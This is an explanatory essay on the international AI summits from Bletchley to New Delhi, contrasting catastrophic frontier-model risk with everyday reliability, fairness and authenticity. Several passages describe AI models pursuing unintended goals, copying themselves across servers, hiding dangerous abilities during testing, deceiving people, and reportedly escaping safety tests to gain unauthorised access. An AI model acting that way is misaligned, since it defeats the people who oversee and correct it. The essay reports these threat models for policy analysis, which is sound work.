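# Everyday trustworthiness and catastrophic frontier risk in the AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

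## The AI summits and the two meanings of safe AI

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, AI companies and researchers discuss how to manage artificial intelligence. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Switzerland will host the next in Geneva in 2027. The Bletchley meeting focused on the catastrophic harm that the most capable AI models might cause. At the New Delhi meeting in February 2026, the hosts put economic development and access to AI first, and their safety track dealt largely with trust, meaning whether AI works reliably, treats people fairly and lets them tell real content from fake.

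Observers disagree about what happened to safety over the course of the summits. In *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) quoted Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Brakel complained that delegates had discussed risks in the corridors, from child safety to loss of control, but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome". Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the final declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

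Balaraman Ravindran, the computer scientist who chaired the summit's working group on safety, rejects the idea that India abandoned safety. When Nidhi Singh of the think tank Carnegie India suggested in a June 2026 interview that New Delhi had discussed safety, though not "in the same form" as Bletchley, he answered, "Yes, exactly" (Singh and Ravindran, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, 2026).

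Much of this quarrel is about what "safe" means. It can mean that AI will not help cause a catastrophe, or that people can use it, or live with others' use of it, without suffering more ordinary harms. Common definitions cover both. Sengupta (2026), in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, describes AI safety as the effort to make systems work reliably and securely and to prevent harm to individuals, communities, democratic institutions and whole societies. A government can therefore shift its focus from one kind of harm to the other and still sincerely say it is working on safety.

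### Four summits

| Date | Host | Title | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration |
| May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom (Seoul) | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration; Frontier AI Safety Commitments by companies |
| February 2025 | France (Paris) | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
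| February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration; New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments by companies |

The British hosts convened the meeting for a narrow purpose, to settle the next steps for developing the most advanced AI safely, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attended all four summits. In Singh and Cuéllar's *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (2026), he recalls the mood at Bletchley as hopeful but worried that the technology might help ill-intentioned people make a biological or chemical weapon, or break into a hospital's computers. Besides the declaration, governments and companies at Bletchley agreed that states should test new models before release. *For People, Planet, and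 Progress*, by Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), reports that several governments then set up AI safety institutes, public bodies with the technical staff to do such testing.

In Seoul, sixteen companies formally joined the process by signing voluntary commitments. They agreed, among other things, to set risk thresholds, levels of danger beyond which they would not develop or deploy a model without further safeguards. As Sengupta notes, the hosts had already added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, and the full title of the Seoul Declaration includes the phrase "safe, innovative and inclusive AI". The news outlet Transformer therefore oversimplifies Seoul when it describes safety as the sole focus of the first two summits.

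The larger change came in Paris, where President Emmanuel Macron's government focused the meeting on investment, public benefit and sustainability. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. The British government said that the text did too little about national security, while the United States objected to European regulation that might slow innovation. Cuéllar calls the French shift "predictable and reasonable", because once governments agree that a technology matters, the obvious next question is what they can do with it. He also thinks the French wanted to show that Europe had ambitions beyond regulating other people's products.

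India then held the first summit in the Global South, the summit documents' loose term for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Cuéllar heard people on the convention floor talk about crop yields, public services and what AI would mean for their jobs and families. The word "safety" had not appeared in a summit's title since Bletchley. Cyrus Hodes co-founded AI Safety Connect, a group that ran its own events around the New Delhi meeting. Asianet Newsable quoted him there as saying that the word "keeps missing from the title" and that he feared it was missing from the agenda too.

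### Where safety sat in New Delhi

The Indian organisers arranged their programme under three themes, or "sutras": People, Planet and Progress. Beneath these they set up seven working groups, which they called "chakras". The Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists them as follows:

- Human Capital, on skills and changes in work
- Inclusion for Social Empowerment, on AI that serves diverse communities
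- Safe and Trusted AI, on transparency, accountability and shared safeguards
- Science, on AI in research
- Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency, on energy and other resources
- Democratizing AI Resources, on access to computing power, data and models
- AI for Economic Development and Social Good, on putting successful uses to work at scale

Safety was thus the subject of only one of the seven groups, and it had no precedence over the other subjects. Ravindran led the Safe and Trusted AI group with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan, and its members came only from governments and international organisations. The group produced a plan for a Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of tests, benchmarks and good practice for countries that lack the means to develop their own. It also produced a guidance note on the issues that a national AI policy should address.

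In its account of the group's work, the bureau, which is the Indian government's press office, said that AI must be reliable, transparent and accountable if the public is to have confidence in it. The bureau did not mention biological weapons or loss of control. But the organisers were still aware of such dangers. Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* quotes Abhishek Singh, head of the government's IndiaAI Mission, as saying before the summit that the safety and security of the most advanced models "remain on the table". He also said that the conversation had moved on from Bletchley and that, over two years, "the worst has not come true".

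This arrangement drew two complaints that sound similar but call for different remedies. Nicolas Miailhe, another co-founder of AI Safety Connect, told Transformer that he feared "dilution", with the work begun at Bletchley getting less attention among seven themes. A commentary from the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, objected to making safety a separate theme at all, because the other six depend on it. An AI tutor or a crop-advice service that runs on an unsafe model has the same flaws as the model. Having fewer themes would address Miailhe's concern, while building safety into all seven could address the Atlantic Council's.

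### The terms of the debate

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models of its day. The governments at Bletchley used nearly the same definition. Under this definition, the models that qualify change over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when the governments met, but it has long since stopped being one.

Extreme risk means the risk of catastrophic harm from a frontier model. The usual example is a model that guides someone with little training through making a dangerous pathogen. Extreme risks also include large cyberattacks and loss of human control, in which a system pursues goals its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it. The term in the Seoul texts is "severe risk".

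Everyday harms are those people meet in ordinary use of AI, such as wrong advice, discrimination, fraud and emotional dependence. When Nidhi Singh asked Ravindran which danger gets too little attention, he chose dependence. He gave the example of someone who is rude to another person online and then talks it over with a chatbot, and cited a study suggesting that this person may be less likely to apologise because the chatbot takes their side. One such case is not a catastrophe, but Ravindran worries about what follows when the habit spreads, to children among others.

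Trust is what people feel towards a system. A patient who follows a chatbot's medical advice because it sounds confident trusts the chatbot, whether or not the advice is good. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that would justify relying on the system, such as a record of correct diagnoses on similar patients. People may trust a bad system, which is how many everyday harms begin, or avoid a good one and lose its benefits. Ravindran wants both trust and trustworthiness when he tells Singh that AI should be safe and "should also be seen as safe". Testing and repair make a system more trustworthy, while a good advertising campaign can raise trust without changing the system.

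Reliability, fairness and authenticity are the qualities that matter most for trustworthiness at the summits. A reliable system does its job correctly and consistently. The Indian government's chatbot Kisan e-Mitra answers more than 20,000 questions a day from farmers about a support scheme, in 11 regional languages. It is reliable if its answers are consistently right in every language. A fair system does not treat people worse for reasons that should not count. Tenant-screening software would be unfair if it marked down one of two equally qualified applicants because of a surname. Authenticity concerns whether people can tell where content came from and whether AI made or altered it. A label on a news photograph would help if it recorded which camera took the picture and what software later changed. At the opening in New Delhi, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called watermarking and clear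 source standards "increasingly necessary" (Indian Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

Other bodies take a broader view. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted principles for trustworthy AI that also cover inclusive growth, human rights, transparency and accountability.

These categories sort harms by their size and by how they reach people, not by technology, so the same tool can cause both kinds. With a deepfake, a fabricated recording or image of a real person, a criminal can imitate a daughter's voice and talk a pensioner out of her savings. A political operative can use the same software to fake a candidate's withdrawal the night before an election and disrupt a national vote. The first is plainly an everyday harm. Whether the second is an extreme risk depends on how much damage counts as extreme, and on whether a frontier model did anything that older software could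 not have done.

### What the Bletchley governments put first

The two meanings of safe AI were already hard to separate at Bletchley. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists deceptive content among the risks of daily life and, a paragraph later, disinformation among the dangers that frontier systems may amplify.

The Bletchley Declaration addresses everyday harms before catastrophic ones, so the summits did not simply move from catastrophe at Bletchley to wider concerns in New Delhi. The declaration opens with AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". Its signatories then note that AI is already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that it poses significant risks there. They list fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy among the issues governments need to address, and affirm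 "the necessity and urgency" of doing so. They turn to frontier AI and the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" only after this. Later, they welcome policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

The summits therefore differ in their priorities. In the text, the governments welcomed other international bodies' existing efforts on everyday harms, but set their own agenda for frontier risks: a shared scientific understanding of the dangers, national policies based on the risks, better tools for safety testing, and future summits. During the Bletchley meeting, Fortune (2023) was already contrasting worries about AI's immediate impact with "more arcane fears" of a future rogue system.

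### Three aims

The Indian hosts' first priority in New Delhi was spreading the benefits of AI to people who do not yet have them. The summit therefore did more than reverse the earlier choice by putting everyday harm first and leaving extreme risk to other forums. Governments at the summits have pursued this aim alongside two others, preventing catastrophe and preventing everyday harm. Meeting one aim does not guarantee the others, and the aims can conflict. A crop-advice service can reach every village and still recommend the wrong dose of pesticide. Even if every dose is right, the service could run on a model that would also help somebody culture a pathogen. A company that withholds its strongest model for fear of misuse also withholds it from hospitals.

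The Washington think tank Brookings (2026) judged that the summit had moved the global agenda from "AI safety" to diffusion, adoption and development. There is a moral case for spreading AI's benefits in this way. The summit's motto was "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and Perrigo (2026) reports in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, welcomed it for making it credible to talk about human flourishing. But giving people a technology and protecting them from its faults are different tasks, and participants often counted them as one. Ravindran defends the summit's record by estimating that more than 60 percent of its events dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". Because this estimate combines safety with access and other topics, it is unclear how many events dealt with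 harm of any kind. The press bureau also classed a proposed scheme to make AI affordable for informal workers as part of Safe and Trusted AI.

Some measures serve two aims. In New Delhi, leading AI companies pledged to strengthen testing of their models in under-represented languages, which should make the models more useful to speakers of those languages and less likely to mislead them. Their other pledge, to publish anonymised figures on how people use AI, is mainly useful for policy on jobs and skills. Ravindran still counts it as a safety measure because he regards handing a job to AI that is not ready to act independently as a safety problem.

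Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social consequences, called the New Delhi Declaration another round of "generic voluntary promises" on an agenda that suits the industry, "not one that meaningfully protects the public" (AFP report in Free Malaysia Today, 2026). Ravindran can tell critics who wanted more attention to frontier risk that his group was doing a different kind of safety work. That doesn't answer Kak, whose complaint is about protecting ordinary people, because he defends the summit on the same grounds.

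## The case for putting extreme risks from frontier models first

People who want the summits to concentrate on extreme risks argue that the worst AI harms would be too large to recover from, that a handful of companies make the decisions that could cause them, and that governments can prevent them only by acting together. They think a meeting of governments and AI companies can help prevent these harms in ways that other bodies cannot. Few of them dismiss everyday harms, but other organisations already work on discrimination, fraud and misinformation, so they think a small group of senior people should spend its time on the danger that no other forum covers.

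### Harms that leave no second chance

A week before the Bletchley meeting, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who convened it, gave a simple version of the argument in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He counted losing control of AI among the "most unlikely but extreme" dangers. He said that some experts thought it would never happen and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it, but that leaders had a duty to act because the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it did happen.

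An unlikely disaster can deserve priority if it would be severe enough, which is why homeowners insure against fire. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that kills ten million people has an expected loss of ten thousand lives, more than many harms that are certain to occur. The weakness of this reasoning is that nobody knows whether one in a thousand is the right figure, and a big enough imagined disaster can outweigh anything. A stronger argument is that people may be unable to recover from an extreme harm and learn from it.

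*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 25 researchers, describes how people might permanently lose control of AI. Developers train a system with a reward that only roughly captures what they want, and the system learns to pursue something else. If it is skilled enough, it might copy itself across servers, as computer worms do, and human intervention could then come too late. The researchers argue that the costs of being unprepared for this "far outweigh those of premature preparation".

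Some irreversible steps are much more ordinary, such as publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. The developer cannot recall the copies afterwards. Participants at Bletchley made this point about openly released models with dangerous capabilities, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023). By contrast, a bank that finds that its loan software discriminates can switch the software off and compensate the applicants.

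Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and engineers fixed the causes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give several reasons this approach may fail for frontier AI. A global or irreversible harm leaves no chance to do better next time. Capabilities may improve suddenly, before anyone has built the safeguards. A model might hide a dangerous ability during testing, and competition might push companies to hurry. Everyday harms, by contrast, usually arrive as thousands of separate cases, so a regulator can study the early ones and prevent some of the later ones.

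People can learn from near misses, so the contrast is not complete. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission noted that AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Such incidents are useful warnings if companies report them, but a small accident will not necessarily come before a large one.

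### Few developers, and no borders

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that much of the danger could come from a few decisions inside AI companies, such as whether to begin a large training run and whether to release the finished model. Few organisations can afford training runs that large. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, therefore placed responsibility mainly on well-resourced technology companies and the governments of the countries that house them. An international summit can bring together the leading developers of frontier models because there are so few of them, but it could not do the same for the hundreds of thousands of employers who might use a biased hiring tool.

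A catastrophe involving a frontier model could have victims in any country. A group in one country could use a model from a second to make a pathogen that spreads through a third. A government that restrains only its own companies leaves its people exposed to models built elsewhere, and its companies may lose ground to foreign rivals. Sunak used this reasoning to defend inviting China, saying that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

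Rival countries share some interests in reducing these risks. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Cambridge AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh points out that China, the United States and Britain all have far more computer systems to protect than any criminal gang. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank expects governments to agree fairly easily on keeping AI from helping to make biological weapons, which an international treaty already bans.

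Frank also noticed a drawback to this harmony. The Bletchley talks on cybersecurity seemed to cover only attacks by non-state groups, although many officials and experts in Washington worry most about China. Discussing attacks by states would have set the guests against one another, because rivals find it harder to agree on the dangers they pose to each other than on terrorists and rogue software.

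### Why a small, specialised forum

The British hosts openly planned to divide the work with others. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for the public, they limited the meeting to about 100 participants and two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation to national governments and existing international efforts, including the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 group of rich democracies was drafting voluntary rules. Despite the narrow agenda, the hosts did not invite only rich countries. Frank counted nine countries at Bletchley that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

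Ó hÉigeartaigh made the fullest case for specialisation after the Paris summit, where participating organisations had to present companies' safety work in hotels around the city. He wrote that it "would be a mistake" to combine extreme risk with faster AI development, inclusion and present harms at the Indian summit, because people understand these issues better separately and the communities behind them would quarrel. The likely result was watered-down texts that made little progress on any of the issues. Extreme risks also call for different participants, such as weapons specialists and engineers who test models. He thought a narrow agenda had a better chance of winning over the United States, since it would not require broad regulation across society.

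The September 2026 statement gives some evidence on that last prediction. It dealt with frontier models, yet the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. This suggests that a narrow agenda is not enough to bring in the countries that matter most. It does not prove Ó hÉigeartaigh wrong, because the signatories asked for mandatory testing before release and raised the possibility of a new international body, and governments willing to discuss frontier models might still refuse those demands.

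The weakest premise in the case for specialisation is that other bodies already deal with everyday harms. A forum can discuss discrimination without reducing it. If the bodies on the British list cannot change what companies and public agencies do, leaving everyday harms to them amounts to neglecting those harms.

### What ministers agreed in Seoul

According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the specialists wanted a firmer science of frontier risk, a place for companies to present and improve their safety policies, and cooperation across geopolitical divides. To strengthen the science, Sunak proposed an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, led the resulting report, and the panel finished an interim edition in time for the Seoul summit.

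Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union then described the dangers more precisely in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the signatories. China took part in the talks but did not sign. The ministers recognised two families of severe risk:

- **Help with weapons.** A model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them.
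- **Evasion of human oversight.** A model might get round its safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy and adapt itself without human approval.

A model can help with weapons only if someone with bad intentions uses it, so testers mainly need to know what the model can do. But a model may evade oversight without such a person, so the ministers wrote of a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight, meaning both what it can do and what it tends to do. Propensity is harder to test because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, an advanced system might behave differently when someone is evaluating it. The ministers did not name large cyberattacks as a third family of risks, though the Bletchley governments had singled out cybersecurity as a special concern.

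The ministers also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set the levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would together decide where risks become severe.

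### The companies' procedure

The companies made their promises a day earlier, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, as copied in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs. The first four set out the procedure for deciding about a model:

1. **Assess the model.** The company examines the risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work.
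2. **Set a threshold.** The company states the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it is adequately reduced. It explains how it chose that point, gives examples and monitors how close the model is to it.
3. **Name the mitigations.** The company describes how it will keep risk within the threshold, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or protecting its weights from theft.
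4. **Decide.** The company goes ahead only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve this, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The remaining paragraphs commit companies to improving these methods, assigning staff and resources to them, publishing how they carry them out, and explaining how outsiders are involved. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework, its own policy for applying the procedure, before the Paris summit. By November 2025, twenty companies had signed and eight of them had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

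Companies may define a threshold, for example, by what a model can do or by an estimate of the harm it might cause. Other industries often use estimates of harm. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to pose a risk of death to a member of the public greater than one in 10,000 per year.

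Estimates for AI are much less reliable than that. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and base its decisions mainly on those capabilities.

### One model, from test to decision

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron. The model and all the numbers here are invented. Before testing Heron, the company decides that releasing it must add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by terrorists.

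The company's experts then estimate what would exceed this limit. They guess that two groups a year would try to use such a model, and that expert-level guidance would raise each group's chance of success from 1 percent to 2 percent. This would add about 2 percentage points to the yearly chance that a group succeeds, twenty times the limit. Heron must not give such guidance to novices unless strong safeguards are in place.

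No one can test this by staging an attack, so the company uses a substitute task. Volunteers with basic training in biology plan a harmless laboratory procedure about as difficult as the dangerous one. The company sets its capability threshold at a 25 percent success rate. Ten percent of the volunteers produce a workable plan with an ordinary search engine, and 40 percent do with Heron, so the model has crossed the threshold.

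Crossing the threshold does not rule out a release, but the company must add safeguards. It trains Heron to refuse dangerous requests, filters questions and answers, and checks who is asking about pathogens. It also protects the weights, because a thief could remove the refusals. To bring the added risk down from 2 points to 0.1, these measures must stop at least 95 percent of attackers. The company hires 100 specialists to play the attackers, and three get through. That leaves an estimated added risk of 0.06 points, and the company releases Heron through its own online service. It could not make the same calculation if it published the weights, since users could then remove the safeguards.

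The decision looks mechanical, but it depends on several guesses:

| Groups that try each year | Attackers who get past the safeguards | Added yearly chance of an attack | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 0.06 points | Release |
| 2 | 6% | 0.12 points | Hold back |
| 6 | 3% | 0.18 points | Hold back |

The test of 100 specialists is too small to settle which of the first two rows is right. If the true success rate were 6 percent, a test with 100 attackers would still produce three or fewer successes about one time in seven. Laboratory tests also can't show whether two groups or six would try, which is a question for intelligence agencies. The limit of 0.1 points is a moral choice about how much danger the public should bear in return for the model's benefits.

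Interpreting the capability test also takes judgement. Bengio and colleagues write that tests can show a model has dangerous abilities but "cannot reliably rule them out", because a slightly different setting or a later improvement may reveal them. They recommend large safety margins. If 22 percent of the volunteers had succeeded with Heron, a cautious company would have treated the threshold as crossed.

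Real safety frameworks are usually vaguer than this example. Many do not explicitly connect a capability to the damage it might do, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Fixing the limit in advance at least makes it harder for a company to decide that a bad result is acceptable after seeing it. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge.

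### The companies set their own limits

One objection to the Bletchley and Seoul commitments is that the companies that profit from releasing the models also chose the risk thresholds. Sunak had said that the public should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework". Seven months later, companies promised to take advice from their home governments "as appropriate" and then to judge for themselves whether the remaining risk was low enough. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, recounts that the governments based these promises partly on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted.

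Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a major step such as a pause. A company might behave better or worse than its framework suggests, but the low scores show that the frameworks contain few commitments an outsider could hold a company to.

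Defenders reply that the commitments were a first step. Sunak asked how governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand, and set up a public institute to test models in the meantime. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Bengio welcomed the Seoul promises but said that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Lawmakers can also build on the published promises. A company that combined the best practices from the twelve frameworks would score 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could already meet much stronger rules.

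Lawmakers have since built on these voluntary promises. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit a framework that meets set criteria. This is good evidence that voluntary promises can lead to law. But in California each company writes the framework it is held to, and a vague promise is hard to break. The European approach answers the objection better, because officials decide what a framework must contain.

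The objection therefore holds against the commitments as a permanent arrangement, though many defenders never wanted them to be permanent. It barely weakens the case for a specialised forum, which could take over setting limits. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to set them. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026. The leaders who signed the September 2026 statement suggested an international body that would check compliance and call states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds.

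### Whom the narrow focus served

Many critics thought that focusing on extreme risks benefited large companies. Days before Bletchley, more than 100 trade unions, human rights groups and experts published an open letter to Sunak, which Cantwell-Corn (2023) reproduces in part in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that was too concerned with remote dangers from systems built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wrote that algorithms were already being used to fire workers and profile loan applicants.

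Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had made a related complaint that summer. He called "frontier model" a moving target that "excludes the existing models from governance, regulation, and attention", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. He was responding to an industry group that used the term for models that exceed the most advanced existing ones, which left out every product already on sale. The British government's definition included models that "match or exceed" today's best, so it covered the leading companies' current models but still left out most software that screens tenants or ranks job applicants.

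The claim that focusing on extreme risks favours large companies is weaker when applied to the policies that the strongest supporters of that focus want. Bengio and colleagues propose that governments license exceptionally capable systems, let auditors inspect them from the start of development, and make companies liable for foreseeable harm. These rules would apply mainly to the richest developers, because small, predictable models would be spared undue bureaucracy. The commitments those developers signed in Seoul were far milder and let them appear responsible while giving up little. The critics were right that the focus favoured large companies in practice, even if they were wrong about the motives of many people who worry about catastrophe.

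The usual reply to the charge that frontier risks divert regulators from existing harms is that governments can work on both. Participants at Bletchley noted that work on frontier risks "is not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms, according to the UK government's summary. Bengio and colleagues likewise call it "not a question of either/or". These statements show that the two kinds of work are compatible in principle, but not how officials divided their time and money.

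Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, challenged the ranking of harms in a speech in London on the first day of the Bletchley summit. If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" People who would put extreme risks first can agree that it is, since he may die for lack of treatment and no later correction will help him. Their argument is that others can learn from his case and repair the system, whereas a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody able to do so.

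That reply justifies the choice of subject but not the choice of guests. Most civil society groups in London for the summit met separately at the British Library because the hosts had not invited them to Bletchley. A pandemic or a loss of control over AI would harm their members as much as anyone else. The hosts could have kept the agenda narrow and the meeting small while still giving some seats to people who don't build AI or work in government.

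## The case for putting everyday trustworthiness first

People who would put everyday trustworthiness first start from how AI is used now. Patients ask chatbots about symptoms, and welfare offices use software to help decide who receives benefits. Some of these systems already fail. The failures vary with language and place, and they do the most harm to people with the least recourse. A system that fails its users will either drive them away, so that they lose the help it could give, or mislead those who stay. Supporters of this view therefore think governments should start by finding out whether AI works where people already rely on it.

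### From observed harms to rules about use

These harms are already happening. *Trust in What We See* (2026), a statement by WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video evidence, cites an analysis of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, that counted 6,700 sexualised images an hour. WITNESS also reports that people in India used Grok to make such images of women and girls. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) write in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, that automated welfare decisions have locked people out of benefits with little accountability. Even people who put extreme risks first accept that officials can learn from such cases and prevent later ones.

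The same error does more damage to someone who has no way to check it or appeal. A patient with a family doctor can ask the doctor about a chatbot's advice, but someone who lives half a day from the nearest clinic may simply follow it. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that AI's risks may be more severe in Africa, even though fewer people use it there, because communities are more vulnerable and have fewer resources.

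Some AI failures also depend on where a system is used. At a New Delhi session covered in Digital Watch's *Building Trustworthy AI Foundations and Practical Pathways* (2026), researchers presented ASTRA, a catalogue of 37 AI risks in India. The risks include farming tools that stall on a weak connection and models trained in English that do worse on Hindi questions. A developer who tests only in English on a fast network will miss both problems. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* adds that countries now deploying AI widely may be unable to test it themselves.

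The step from trust to adoption is less secure. *India AI Summit* (Shrikanth G, 2026) reports that speakers at another summit session argued that trust determines adoption and adoption determines impact. But people often adopt tools that don't deserve their trust. The argument still holds, because a bad tool will hurt the people who adopt it, so a government that wants the benefits of AI has reason to fix bad tools whether people avoid them or adopt them.

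If this is right, officials should ask who relies on a system, what they use it for, and who can correct its mistakes. The same model might power a recipe app and a helpline for food rations. A threshold based on the model's capabilities would not distinguish between them, even though a wrong answer from the helpline can leave a family without food and one from the app only spoils dinner.

### Different reasons for the same priority

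Ravindran, who chaired the Safe and Trusted AI group, holds that "trust is broader than safety". In his interview with Singh, he said he wants poorer countries to deploy AI in health care, education and public services, and to work out the guardrails as they go. He also thinks researchers should not wait until they have dealt with existential risk to study wider effects on society, since there are enough people to study both. That is a reason to do both kinds of work at once, but not to put everyday harms first. His case for their priority depends on how much good AI could do in clinics and schools, and on how much people would lose if it were delayed.

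The AI Now Institute's essay starts from corporate power. Deshmukh and her co-authors think governments in the Global South are advertising their populations to AI companies as a way to scale. They ask whether work on linguistic diversity will support local alternatives or only open new markets for the dominant products. On this view, a chatbot with perfect Hindi could still be a failure if a distant company controls it and its users cannot contest what it does. They also warn that voluntary commitments can create an illusion of progress. Ravindran is far less worried about the companies and told his interviewer they were not "the big bad wolf".

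WITNESS starts from human rights. It argues that "safe and trusted AI" is not the same as AI that respects rights, because rights give people legal claims, while the language of trust leaves companies to interpret their own duties.

Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance and her co-authors want AI safety to include African expertise. They count both immediate failures and remote catastrophes as part of the field, and sort African risks into the categories of the International AI Safety Report. They object that African researchers and governments have had little say. Segun and colleagues found concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8 percent of the states measured, and no dedicated AI safety institute on the continent. They propose an African institute and an early warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages.

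These differences affect what would count as success. A shared library of tests, such as the planned Trusted AI Commons, would meet much of Ravindran's demand but very little of the AI Now Institute's.

### Reliability on the questions people bring

To measure reliability, testers collect questions, agree on the right answers, run the system and count its errors. The hard part is choosing questions that resemble the ones people ask.

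*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search from 9 to 22 February 2026, during which the New Delhi summit took place. The 2,100 questions came from same-day BBC reports in six languages, and each had five possible answers. One was about when and where a Lamborghini had crashed in Kanpur. The chatbots were right 79 percent of the time in Hindi and 89 to 91 percent in the other languages.

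The AI systems' errors in Hindi came from poor searching rather than poor command of the language, which they wrote fluently. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and picked up details that differed from the original report. Across all six languages, failures to find the right source caused more than 70 percent of the errors.

Even these scores overstate the chatbots' accuracy. The BBC is easy to find online, and when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options in a one-day check, scores fell by 16 to 17 percent on average. When they added a small false detail to the questions, as a user who misremembers a story might, accuracy fell to between 19 and 70 percent. An AI model also wrote the questions, so although they test how chatbots handle the news, they aren't evidence of what Hindi speakers want to know about it.

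*Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 3,153 WhatsApp messages that mothers, pregnant women and carers had sent to a maternal health charity in India. Human reviewers marked each message as an emergency, not urgent, or too vague to judge, and the models did the same. Of the Hindi messages, 83 percent were written in the Roman alphabet, although most tests of AI models use Hindi's own script.

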